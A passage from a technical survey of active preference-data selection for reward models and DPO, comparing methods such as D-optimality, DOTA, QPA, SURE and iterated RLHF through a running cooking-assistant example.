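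Finding the best batch among 20,000 candidates would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They start with the whole pool in the matrix, calculate how much the determinant depends on each candidate, and take the candidates with the largest values. If the pool contains k copies of a comparison that points in a direction of its own, each copy gets 1/k of the value a single copy would get. Common types of comparison therefore rank low. But the method doesn't recalculate the values after each choice, so if two copies of a rare comparison both rank high enough, both go into the batch.

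The experiments covered eight selection rules, three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each test prompt, the researchers compared the reward model's ranking of 500 responses with that of a stronger "golden" reward model, which had also supplied the labels. They also measured the golden model's score for the reward model's top-ranked response. Over five random seeds, D-optimality outperformed the other rules on both measures and varied less between runs. A version that also counted labels from earlier rounds performed similarly, possibly because the last layer had only 64 units, so a batch of 125 or more comparisons could cover every direction by itself. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the results further.

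These results are cleaner than ActiveDPO's because they cover more selection rules and repeat every run, but they also use the same reward model to label and to evaluate. They come from a small network that takes frozen embeddings as input and retrains in minutes. Shen and colleagues suggest that the method works because the embeddings are already close to linear features, and note that it depends on good embeddings. Neither paper's findings conflict with Oh and colleagues' experiments, where random choice did well, because those experiments tested a rule based on uncertainty and margins, not gradient directions.

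### Comparisons across prompts

The two responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, but Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. The labeller then judges whether, say, the advice to throw out the rice is a better answer to its question than the lentil soup recipe is to its own. With 500 prompts and ten responses to each, this raises the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to about 12.5 million. (The paper's figure of 25 million counts each pair twice.) The researchers still applied each rule to only 20,000 candidate pairs.

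Comparing answers to different prompts improved efficiency in most cases for every rule. D-optimality remained the best, but the rule that picks comparisons with p closest to one half gained the most, possibly because answers to the same prompt often have equal scores when they are nearly identical. Answers to different prompts with equal scores almost always differ in substance, which would supply the difference factor that a pure uncertainty rule lacks.

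It is less clear whether this would work with people, who may find the question about rice and soup meaningless. A golden reward model can always pick a winner because it scores any response to any prompt. But its scores for different prompts may not be comparable, because adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change how well the model fits ordinary comparisons. The method also doesn't carry over directly to DPO, where the term that depends on the prompt cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

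### Which directions are worth covering

V treats uncertainty in every direction as equally worth removing. Zhao and Jun object that a developer who only needs the right order can often tolerate a very uncertain margin. If the estimated margin is 4 ± 3, the first response is better anywhere in the interval, whereas at 0.5 ± 1 either response could be better. A rule based on the width of the interval would choose the comparison with the margin of 4 ± 3, even though another label there would not change the order.

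Their alternative, called remaining uncertainty, is the half-width of the interval minus the size of the estimated margin. It is −1 for the first comparison and 0.5 for the second. They prove that using it can save many labels. For example, if 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a true margin of 1 and the other has a true margin of 0.1, a width rule needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to get every order right, because it keeps shrinking all the intervals equally. The new rule needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The saving depends on the intervals containing the true margins. If an overconfident model puts the rice margin at 4 ± 1 in favour of reheating, the rule will not select that comparison for labelling, so the mistake will go uncorrected.

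Zhao and Jun left open how to choose comparisons to improve the final policy instead of the reward model. A few months later, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, proposed an answer for DPO. They use the same gradient difference d and a similar information matrix, but measure how well the labels identify the directions that affect the policy's performance. For example, if the assistant's likely answers never differ in warmth, uncertainty about the weight on warmth does no harm, so no labels are needed to reduce it. Han, Goyal and Ma prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and both bounds depend on the choice of comparisons in the same way. Their criterion therefore reflects the real difficulty of the problem, not only a worst case, at least within the simplified class of policies they analyse.

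Han and colleagues choose all the comparisons before collecting any labels, which suits a developer who sends a vendor a single large batch. Every margin under DPO starts at zero, so a rule based on margins can't work at that stage, but the gradient differences already vary. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's preference data, their designs needed fewer labels than common selection rules to reach the same performance.

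### Pointing the gradient at a target

A developer who has examples of what the model should do can look for training data whose gradients point the same way. Xia and colleagues start from a standard approximation. If the model takes a small training step on example z, the loss on a target example z′ changes by about

−(step size) × (gradient on z′ · gradient on z).

A positive dot product means that training on z should also reduce the loss on the target. The method uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients instead of the dot product, so that short examples don't dominate, and adjusts the formula for the Adam optimiser. Training on the 5% of examples with the highest values often beat training on all 270,000.

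Choosing by the gradient's direction can reverse a choice based on V. With V = diag(10, 1), (0, 1) ranks above (3, 0) on coverage. But if the target's gradient is (1, 0), then (3, 0) ranks higher on cosine, with a value of 1 compared with 0 for (0, 1).

If the two possible labels of an unlabelled comparison are weighted by the reward model's own probabilities, their updates cancel, so the comparison's expected influence is always exactly zero. Influence can therefore rank labelled comparisons or single responses, but ranking unlabelled comparisons requires a modification, such as ignoring the sign of each label's influence before averaging.

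*Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by working with single responses. Its method, UGDA, trains a policy against the average score of three reward models and saves the responses the policy writes during training. It keeps the half on which the three models disagree most, and then the half of those with the greatest influence on a validation set of good answers, which leaves 25%. GPT-4 rates each remaining response from 1 to 5, and the reward models train on the ratings.

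The disagreement filter measures how uncertain the reward models are about a response's quality. The influence filter appears to use the policy's gradient on the response, so it indicates whether training the policy to write that response would also make the good answers more likely. That is an indirect guide to which ratings would improve a reward model.

The fairest comparison is with a random 25% of the same responses, also rated by GPT-4. A larger reward model scored the policies.

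| Reward model and selection | Reward accuracy, helpful | Reward accuracy, harmless | Policy score, helpful | Policy score, harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, random | 66.4% | 66.1% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2B, UGDA | 69.3% | 68.5% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-7B, random | 69.2% | 69.2% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-7B, UGDA | 72.1% | 71.2% | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The accuracy gains of two to three points should be discounted because Sun and colleagues took the validation answers from the test sets of the same two tasks, so the method was choosing data that resembled the test. Outside benchmarks are safer evidence, and UGDA still beat random selection on them, by 13.6 to 11.8 on Arena-Hard and 6.1 to 5.4 on MT-Bench-101. Dropping either filter made the policies worse, but the results were sensitive to how much each filter removed. Moving the two cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7 changed one policy's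 harmlessness score from 0.31 to 0.89, a larger difference than any between UGDA and random selection.

### DOTA: a stand-in for the gradient

When a reward model does the labelling, the main expense is the computation needed to write responses and train on them. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DOTA, a system designed to avoid writing responses to questions that would teach the policy little. DOTA groups similar questions into clusters (125 for Anthropic's data). It samples a few questions from a cluster, has the policy answer them and a reward model pick the winners, and calculates how useful those comparisons are. It then moves to the cluster with the highest total of average usefulness and a bonus, which shrinks as DOTA samples that cluster more often. The bonus serves a similar purpose to V, but applies to clusters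 instead of directions.

The measure of usefulness, preference perplexity, is

log π(losing response) − log π(winning response),

where π is the response's probability under the current policy. Zhang and colleagues present it as a cheap substitute for the size of the DPO gradient. That gradient is the gradient of this log-ratio multiplied by β and by the probability the implicit reward gives to the wrong order. They keep the policy close to the reference, so the probability stays near one half and they treat it as constant. What remains is the gradient of the log-ratio, which they replace with the log-ratio itself.

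The last step doesn't follow, because the value of a function doesn't determine its slope. In the toy recipe model, the lentil soup pair has a margin of 0.08 and a gradient of length 3.6. A pair with d = (1, 1) has a margin of 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86, more than ten times as large, and a gradient of length 1.4. The derivation also holds constant the one factor that makes the DPO gradient larger when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order.

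Preference perplexity is easier to justify as a way of finding mistakes. It is high when the policy is more likely to write the losing response than the winning one, and Wu and colleagues also found that confident mistakes are the most useful comparisons once the labels are known. However, it also depends on length. If the tokens in both responses have an average log-probability of −1, a winner of 300 tokens and a loser of 200 give a value of 100, while swapping the lengths gives −100. DOTA will therefore tend to favour comparisons in which the longer response won, which could teach the policy to write longer responses.

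The measure worked, whatever the reason. These scores are averages over nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and computation is in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

| Model | Random 30% of questions | DOTA, 30% | All questions | Computation, random / DOTA / all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.25 | 42.79 | 42.43 | 5.8 / 6.0 / 19.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.44 | 52.60 | 52.90 | 3.3 / 3.4 / 11.0 |
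| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.89 | 45.57 | 45.79 | 1.8 / 1.9 / 6.3 |

DOTA matched training on all the data with less than a third of the computation, and beat random choice by about three points with almost the same amount. On Llama-3-8B, sampling equally from every cluster scored 39.65, barely better than random, and always choosing from the cluster with the highest preference perplexity scored 40.87. Combining the two scored 42.79, so coverage helped little by itself but added nearly two points to selection that already targeted mistakes.

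It's harder to tell how much DOTA's warm-up helps. This step adjusts the question embeddings using responses to 3% of the questions. In one table, clustering without the warm-up has exactly the same accuracy as random choice for all three models, and the same computation after rounding. This looks like a copying error. A separate test on open-ended questions gives more plausible results. Without the warm-up, the Llama model's score fell from 61.88 to 60.38, still well above the 57.21 for random choice.

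## Choosing comparisons the current policy is likely to produce

A label can improve a reward model without improving the policy. If the cooking assistant never suggests drying fresh pasta in a tumble dryer, a label that lowers the score of that suggestion won't change its answers. Policy-aware sampling avoids such labels by comparing responses that the current policy, or a good policy, is likely to write.

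### Where errors in the reward model do harm

Suppose 90% of the comparisons in a test set come from various other models and 10% resemble what the assistant will write after training. One reward model ranks 90% of the first group and 40% of the second correctly, for an average of 85%. Another ranks 80% of each group correctly. The first reward model has the higher average, but it misranks most of the comparisons that resemble the assistant's answers.

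Experiments have also found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured accuracy separately on the starting policy's responses and on UltraFeedback's, and found that even a reward model that ranks responses perfectly can train a policy poorly. The paper squeezed the true scores closer together without changing their order. A policy trained on the squeezed scores did worse than policies trained with less accurate reward models, because a policy learns from the differences between the scores of the responses it samples. Choosing other comparisons may not help with squeezed scores, but it can change which responses the reward model scores wrongly.

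A short derivation shows which errors count. Let r be the true score and r̂ the learned one. Write J(π, r) for the average score that policy π earns under r, minus the β penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Let π* be the best policy under the true score and π̂ the policy that training finds by maximising J(π, r̂). The loss from using the learned score splits into three parts:

J(π*, r) − J(π̂, r) = [J(π*, r) − J(π*, r̂)] + [J(π*, r̂) − J(π̂, r̂)] + [J(π̂, r̂) − J(π̂, r)].

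The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy beats π̂ under the learned score. Each of the other brackets compares two scores for the same policy, so the penalty cancels and only the difference between r and r̂ remains. Therefore

loss ≤ (average of |r − r̂| on the best policy's responses) + (average of |r − r̂| on the trained policy's responses).

The tumble dryer appears in neither average, so an error there costs nothing. The direction of an error matters too. On the best policy's responses, the harm comes from scores that are too low, which hide good answers. On the trained policy's responses, it comes from scores that are too high, which attract the policy to bad ones. (If training stops short of the maximum, the middle bracket can be positive and adds to the loss.)

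Before training, a developer can't sample from the best policy, which nobody knows, or the trained policy, which doesn't exist yet. The current policy is a stand-in for the trained policy and gets closer to it as training proceeds, but it may be a poor stand-in for the best policy.

### Four answers about rice

Suppose the assistant has only four possible answers to the question about rice left out overnight, and β = 0.5. The e^(score/β) formula from the derivation of DPO gives each answer's probability after training.

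| Answer | True score | Learned score | Starting policy | After training | After correcting the score for reheating | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask how long it sat out | 1 | 1 | 60% | 50.1% | 92.1% | 50.1% |
| Smell it and decide | 0 | 0 | 38% | 4.3% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Reheat it (friendly) | −2 | 3 | 1% | 45.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Throw it out (blunt) | 3 | −1 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 45.6% |
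| Average true score | | | 0.61 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 1.87 |

The reward model makes two large mistakes, and training on its scores leaves the assistant worse than before. Among 100 random pairs of responses from the starting policy, about two would compare the reheating advice with a different answer. After training, about 50 of 100 would, because the policy has shifted toward the answer with the inflated score. Comparing the policy's own responses now reveals the mistake, and a modest number of labels can correct it.

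The correction raises the average true score from −0.41 to 0.92, only about half of what the best policy would score. The assistant now tells people to throw the rice out about once in 3,600 answers, down from once in 100 at the start. If the developer buys another 1,000 comparisons from the current policy, there is a 43% chance that at least one contains the right answer. In the bound, the error on the trained policy's responses has fallen from 2.28 to almost zero, but the error on the best policy's responses is still 1.82.

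Real reward models are less rigid than this table. Labels on other questions might teach the model to stop favouring long, friendly answers, which would raise the score for throwing the rice out even if nobody labelled that answer. If that doesn't happen, the policy's own samples will be of little help, and the developer will need responses from another source.

### Query-policy misalignment in simulated robots

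The argument for choosing comparisons that reflect the current policy developed in robotics and control, where researchers had noticed that elaborate selection rules often barely beat random choice. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that this happened because the rules selected comparisons to improve the reward model across everything the agent had ever done, and many of those comparisons showed behaviour the agent had since abandoned. In their example, a robot is struggling to pick up blocks, but its supervisor is asked about harming humans, which is important but doesn't help the robot with its current task.

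The researchers demonstrated the problem with a simple navigation task. An agent started near one corner of a square and had to reach the opposite corner quickly, moving up to one unit in each direction per step. It received eight labels, one at a time, each comparing two clips of five steps. The researchers chose the clips in three ways: at random from the agent's whole history, by disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, and from the agent's most recent movements. The first two methods mostly picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned fastest with recent clips. Its learned reward also usefully penalised detours more strictly than the true reward, which was just the negative distance to the goal.

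The full method, QPA, changes very little code. In most tasks it keeps only the latest ten runs in the pool, instead of the latest 100, and picks clips from them at random. It trains one reward model instead of an ensemble. It also makes two changes unrelated to selection. It draws half of the agent's training experience from recent runs, and it cuts each labelled pair of clips into many shorter pairs to get more training data from each label.

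Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six walking, running and standing tasks and three tasks in which a robot arm manipulates an object. They compared it with two established methods, PEBBLE and SURF, both of which chose clips by ensemble disagreement. All the methods received the same number of labels. The last column comes from an agent trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
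| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 79.6% | 50.0% | 84.4% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three on every task, but each average comes from five runs, which varied a lot. PEBBLE's success rate at opening the door had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so the five-point gap between it and QPA is weak evidence that QPA is better at that task. QPA's gain on the walking task is much larger than such variation could easily explain.

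These scores also mix the effect of selection with the effects of the other two changes. A separate experiment on three of the tasks provides better evidence for the argument because it adds only the preference for recent clips to PEBBLE. With this change, the agents learned considerably faster, and the chosen clips became much more typical of the current policy.

Hu and colleagues also tested a broader mix, drawing 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the agent's whole history, hoping to find high-reward behaviour. Performance fell, as old clips showed such behaviour only by luck. This doesn't rule out every kind of broad sampling, because an agent's history contains mostly its own early failures, whereas a language model developer can obtain good responses from a stronger model. If the pool contains only very recent clips, it may come from too few runs, so the two clips in a comparison look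 alike and the label adds little information.

QPA relies on randomness in the agent's actions, rather than on its comparisons, to discover new behaviour. The underlying learning algorithm deliberately keeps some of this randomness, and performance fell when Hu and colleagues removed it. For the rice question, this suggests that a developer who asks only about the policy's own answers needs a policy that still tries unusual ones.

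In the main experiments, a script supplied the labels, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers also ran a small test on the cheetah with 100 human labels, which they provided themselves, and QPA again beat PEBBLE. The cheetah ran more naturally when trained on the human labels. The script compared clips only by forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah sliding forward on its back above one standing still, and agents trained on its labels sometimes rolled over.

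### Learning only what affects behaviour

The best comparisons don't have to come from the current policy if the developer can state directly what the reward model will be used for. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to avoid collecting labels that only distinguish between reward functions leading to the same behaviour. Han and colleagues also avoid such labels in their later work on DPO.

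The rule draws pairs of plausible reward functions and measures how well the two agree on something the developer cares about, such as the ranking of a chosen set of behaviours. It then picks the comparison whose answer should leave the remaining plausible functions in closest agreement. The developer can take the behaviours from the setting where the system will be used, so people could judge simulator clips to prepare a reward function for a real robot. In tests on a synthetic task, an assistive robot and a language task, the rule beat the standard information-gain rule by up to 85% at learning rewards that carried over to new settings.

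This approach needs a representative set of behaviours from the start. When nobody knows what a good policy would do, the selection rule has to estimate this as labels come in.

### SURE: uncertainty on the way to good outcomes

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) proposes such a rule, called SURE. Its setting differs from the cooking assistant's. The developer has a large, fixed record of an agent's steps without rewards, and collects rewards for a small number of them. Each label is a number for a single step, not a comparison between two options. A reward model trained on these labels predicts the missing rewards, and the policy learns from the completed record without acting in the world.

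Zhang and colleagues use the three-part split above, but one of its terms disappears. Their reward model is deliberately pessimistic. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty from every estimate so that, with high probability, no reward is overestimated. An agent trained this way has no inflated scores to chase, and the remaining bound is

loss ≤ (a term fixed by the recorded data) + 2α/(1 − γ) × √(average of σ² where the best policy goes).

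Here σ² is the uncertainty about a step's reward, calculated like dᵀV⁻¹d but from the features of one step instead of a gradient difference. The factor α sets the width of the confidence interval, and γ determines how much future rewards count. Labels can't change the first term, so they should be chosen to reduce uncertainty in the places the best policy visits. In the rice example, pessimism would guard against the advice to reheat, so the labels could be used to find the advice to throw the rice out.

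The best policy is unknown, so SURE estimates where it might go. After each batch of labels, it trains a policy on the current rewards and picks out the recorded steps with the highest estimated value. It then calculates how readily an agent could get from each unlabelled step to those valuable ones. The result is a reachability weight ρ, and SURE ranks the steps by

ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²).

Suppose one step has ρ = 0.02 and σ² = 1, giving it a value of 0.01, and another has ρ = 0.001 and σ² = 9, giving it a value of 0.0009. SURE selects the first step for labeling because it is far more likely to lead to a good outcome. A rule based on uncertainty alone would select the second.

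SURE can choose a step that the current policy rarely takes, provided that the step is uncertain and leads towards high estimated rewards, whereas following the policy would mean labelling the steps it takes most often. The estimates come from the current reward model and so may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix some of the original record's distribution into ρ, which keeps the rule from concentrating entirely on places where estimated rewards are currently high.

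The experiments compared SURE with each of its two components alone, with random selection, and with IDRL, an earlier rule designed to select labels that would distinguish between good policies. The figures, averaged over 50 trials, are the percentages of recorded states that had to be labeled for the policy to reach 95% of the performance possible with every reward known.

| Selection rule | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
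| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Reachability only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| IDRL | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |

Choosing comparisons by reachability worked better than choosing them by uncertainty in the mazes, where the layout makes it clear which routes lead to the goal, but worse for HalfCheetah, a running robot with many joints. Multiplying the two measures worked better than using either alone in every environment tested. In a small artificial problem built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, SURE reached 95% of full performance with 12 labels, while random selection needed 132.

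These labels came directly from the simulators, so they lacked the disagreement found among human labelers. Reachability is also most useful when one step leads to another, as in a maze. It has no obvious counterpart for a single answer to a cooking question unless the rule treats each word as a step. Still, the bound gives a reason to look beyond the current policy, and that reason also applies to chat assistants.

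### When a language model's own responses help

Language model researchers call responses on-policy if the model being trained (the policy) wrote them and off-policy if they came from other models or people. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that sampling from the policy helped when the starting policy was unlikely to write the highest-scoring responses, because training could move towards them in stages. When the starting policy already wrote such responses often, fixed data could be enough.

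That can be reconciled with the rice example, where an unlikely good answer stayed hidden, because the scores differ. A policy can learn to produce a rare answer if the reward model scores it highly, but not if the reward model scores it below everything else. Tajwar and colleagues had a reward model score the new samples, so their result is more about how best to use existing labels than about where to collect new ones.

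Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained five models with DPO in two rounds, using either the policy's own responses or UltraFeedback's, which come from assorted models. The same automatic judge, PairRM, labelled both kinds. These are length-adjusted win rates, in per cent, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat benchmark.

| Model | Start | Round 1, off-policy | Round 1, on-policy | Off-policy in both rounds | Off-policy, then on-policy |
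| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively on preferences, gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models' responses in the first round. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own responses. Zephyr did better with other models' responses at first, then improved by 12.5 points when it switched to its own. When it trained on its own responses in both rounds, it reached only 19.2. The three weakest models scored so low that small differences between their scores may be noise, though off-policy responses gave better results every time.

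On-policy responses differ from UltraFeedback's in quality and variety as well as origin, since a weak model's answers are often poor and similar to each other. To separate these properties, Sun and colleagues had Llama-3 answer the same prompts to create a third set of responses for Zephyr. These were off-policy for Zephyr, but better and less varied than UltraFeedback's.

| Responses | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2, after UltraFeedback |
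| --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback (varied, lower quality) | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3's (less varied, higher quality) | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses did no better than Zephyr's, so being off-policy can't explain why UltraFeedback was effective. Sun and colleagues credit its variety. They argue that a model with little preference training first needs to see a wide range of answers, while a more developed one benefits from better answers. Variety and quality changed together in this test, so it doesn't measure the effect of either alone.

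In the second round, using Llama-3's responses instead of UltraFeedback's gave more than half of the improvement that using Zephyr's own responses did. The remaining four-point gap could be a benefit of on-policy data, but it disappears in the ordinary win rate, where the two versions scored 37.0 and 36.9. Much of the apparent benefit of sampling from the policy may therefore come from having better responses.

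Sun and colleagues also suggest a quick test in which the judge compares the policy's responses with those in the pool. If the policy's responses win more than half the time, the developer should train on them, and otherwise on the pool. At the start, Llama-3 won 62% of these comparisons and improved most with its own responses, while Zephyr won 40%, Phi-2 won 23%, and both improved most with the pool. After UltraFeedback training, Zephyr won 66%, and its own responses did become the better source. The test failed once, on a version of Zephyr trained only on its own responses, which won 58% but gained more from the pool.

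In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar split using responses from Qwen2.5-72B, a much stronger model. A lightly trained Mistral model learned more from Qwen's responses than from its own. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 did slightly better with their own, even though a reward model scored Qwen's higher. Results also depended heavily on the outside model. Gemma-2 scored 68.4 on AlpacaEval with its own responses and 65.8 with Qwen's, but only 57.2 with those of Athene-70B, another strong model.

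In InCo-DPO, a stronger model writes the first two, four or eight tokens of a response and the policy finishes it. For Gemma-2, this raised the average reward from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 for Qwen's own responses. A measure of how typical the text was of the policy fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, while Qwen's responses scored 0.54. Gemma-2's AlpacaEval score rose to 71.9, and Llama-3's rose from 48.1 to 50.6.

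Part of that gain may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their method but used recommended settings for the on-policy baseline. The idea is still attractive because it could produce answers that the policy would almost never begin on its own. If a stronger model supplied the words "Throw it", the cooking assistant would probably complete the sentence sensibly, and the missing answer about rice would appear in a comparison.

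### Refreshing the reward model during training

These studies trained policies directly on comparisons, so they don't show what happens to a separate reward model as the policy changes. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured this by training a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, freezing it, and checking its accuracy on pairs of responses from the policy as the policy's training continued. The tasks were artificial ones in which a program could calculate the true score, such as fitting as many words from a list as possible into a short answer. The reward model's accuracy generally fell, and on some tasks it reached about 50%, no better than chance.

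Their method collects new labels throughout training. The policy generates pairs of responses, the true scoring rule labels a few of them, and the reward model trains on those labels. The reward model then labels many more of the policy's pairs, and the policy trains on all the labeled pairs. The updated reward model kept or improved its accuracy with between 2,600 and 5,600 true labels in total, while the frozen one had declined despite having many more labels. On the word-list task, the method needed about 100 new labels to reach a score that took 300 when the policy trained only on true labels.

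In a more realistic chat setting, updating the reward model improved its accuracy earlier in training, but by less than in the artificial tasks, and the policies showed no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval. Singhal and colleagues point out that the reward they were optimising there may not match what AlpacaEval measures.

Meta refreshed its preference data in this way for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. According to Singhal and colleagues, Meta collected preferences at an intermediate stage of training because a reward model's signal can degrade as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the practice is now widespread in industry. They say developers first adopted it because reward models had seen few high-scoring responses and were unreliable on them, and training moves the policy toward such responses.

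Wolf and colleagues studied how best to run the cycle. In each of four rounds, a small policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a larger reward model labelled the answers in place of humans. The researchers then trained a new reward model, followed by a new policy. Policies exploited the reward model less in later rounds. For most versions, the gains faded after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

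The most important choice was what to do with old comparisons. Pooling all of them worked far better than training each new reward model on only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample. The rice example suggests why. Once the assistant stops recommending reheating, its latest responses almost never include that advice. A reward model trained from scratch on those responses alone has no evidence against reheating, so it may score the advice highly again, and the assistant may start giving it again. Reusing the old comparisons requires no new labeling, only the computation to train on them.

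The other main choice was where to start each new policy. Restarting from the original policy every round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation. In the rice example, a policy restarted from the original has a 1% chance of giving the right answer when training begins, compared with 0.02% for one that continues from the first trained policy.

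## How targeted selection narrows the data

Every selection rule gives some kinds of comparison more labels than others, and the next reward model learns from the resulting mix. That mix can narrow in several ways. Groups where the model is weak can crowd out the others. A search never finds kinds of comparison that are missing from the gold set. The selection rule keeps choosing pairs that no label can settle, because the model never gets better at them. And a policy that supplies its own comparisons produces less varied answers as training proceeds.

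### Weak groups crowd out the others

Suppose the cooking assistant is now a general assistant. In the pool, 90% of the comparisons come from everyday prompts, and the reward model misranks 10% of those. The other 10% are about code, and the reward model misranks 30% of those. Out of every 100 comparisons, it misranks 9 everyday ones and 3 about code.

If the developer samples in proportion to error, 75% of the labels go to everyday prompts and 25% to code. If the developer labels only the group with the highest error rate, every label goes to code, even though three quarters of the mistakes are on everyday prompts.

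| How the developer spends 1,000 labels | Everyday | Code | Error rate among labelled comparisons | Correcting weights (everyday, code) | Equivalent random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 900 | 100 | 12% | 1, 1 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to error | 750 | 250 | 15% | 1.2, 0.4 | 893 |
| 900 on code, 100 at random | 90 | 910 | 28% | 10, 0.11 | 111 |
| All on code | 0 | 1,000 | 30% | undefined for everyday | none |

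A correcting weight, also called an importance weight, is a group's share of the pool divided by its share of the labels. Everyday prompts get 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and code gets 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. With these weights, an average over the labels again estimates the average over the pool. The last column shows the effective number of labels after weighting, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the second row that is 1,000²/(750 × 1.2² + 250 × 0.4²), or about 893.

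This figure assumes that the quantity the developer wants to average is distributed the same way in both groups. The error rate differs between them, which here makes the estimate more precise than the figure suggests. Since 1.2 × 10% and 0.4 × 30% both equal 12%, the weighted estimate of the pool's error rate is exactly as precise as one from 1,000 random labels.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) prove a stronger version in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. If a developer could pick each example with probability proportional to its loss, the weighted average loss would equal the pool's average loss, however few examples were labeled. This is impossible in practice because the developer would need to know the losses in advance, but it shows that a good selection rule with the right weights need not lose precision.

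Their weights also allow for the fact that a developer doesn't label the same comparison twice. The weight on the m-th label is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels and q is the probability the rule gave that comparison when it was picked. Under random choice, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. A comparison that was twice as likely to be picked as under random choice gets a weight near 0.5 while most of the pool is still unlabelled.

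Weighting cannot correct for a group that the rule never samples. In the last row of the table, the developer can give code its proper share of 0.1, but the weighted error is then 0.1 × 30% = 3%, when the true figure is 12%. The missing 9 points come from mistakes on everyday comparisons. Farquhar and colleagues show that, in general, the estimate falls short by exactly what the ignored examples would have contributed. Training has the same problem, since a group without labels adds nothing to the gradient. Choosing 100 of the 1,000 comparisons at random makes a correction possible, but each everyday label then has to count ten times, so the 1,000 labels are only as useful as about 111.

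### When correcting the mix makes the model worse

Weighting the chosen data to restore the pool's proportions doesn't always improve the trained model. Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively chosen data with and without the weights. The weights clearly helped linear regression, but they slightly increased the test error of a neural network of about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, even though they removed the bias from the training objective.

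Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A network fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss understates its loss on new data. Active selection picks unusually hard examples, which biases the training loss upward. Removing this second bias leaves the first uncorrected. In linear regression there was little overfitting to cancel, so removing the selection bias helped.

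These models were tiny by current standards, and the result may or may not hold for a reward model with billions of parameters. By the same reasoning, weighting should matter most for a reward model that is only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, because it can't fit every group separately and has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others.

The pool's proportions may also be the wrong target, since they usually reflect which prompts were easy to collect. A developer has good reason to want more than 10% code if they are about to sell the assistant to programmers, or if they think a wrong answer about code does more damage than a dull soup recipe. Changing the proportions is a problem when the selection rule does it without anyone having decided that it should.

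### Questions written to fool a model

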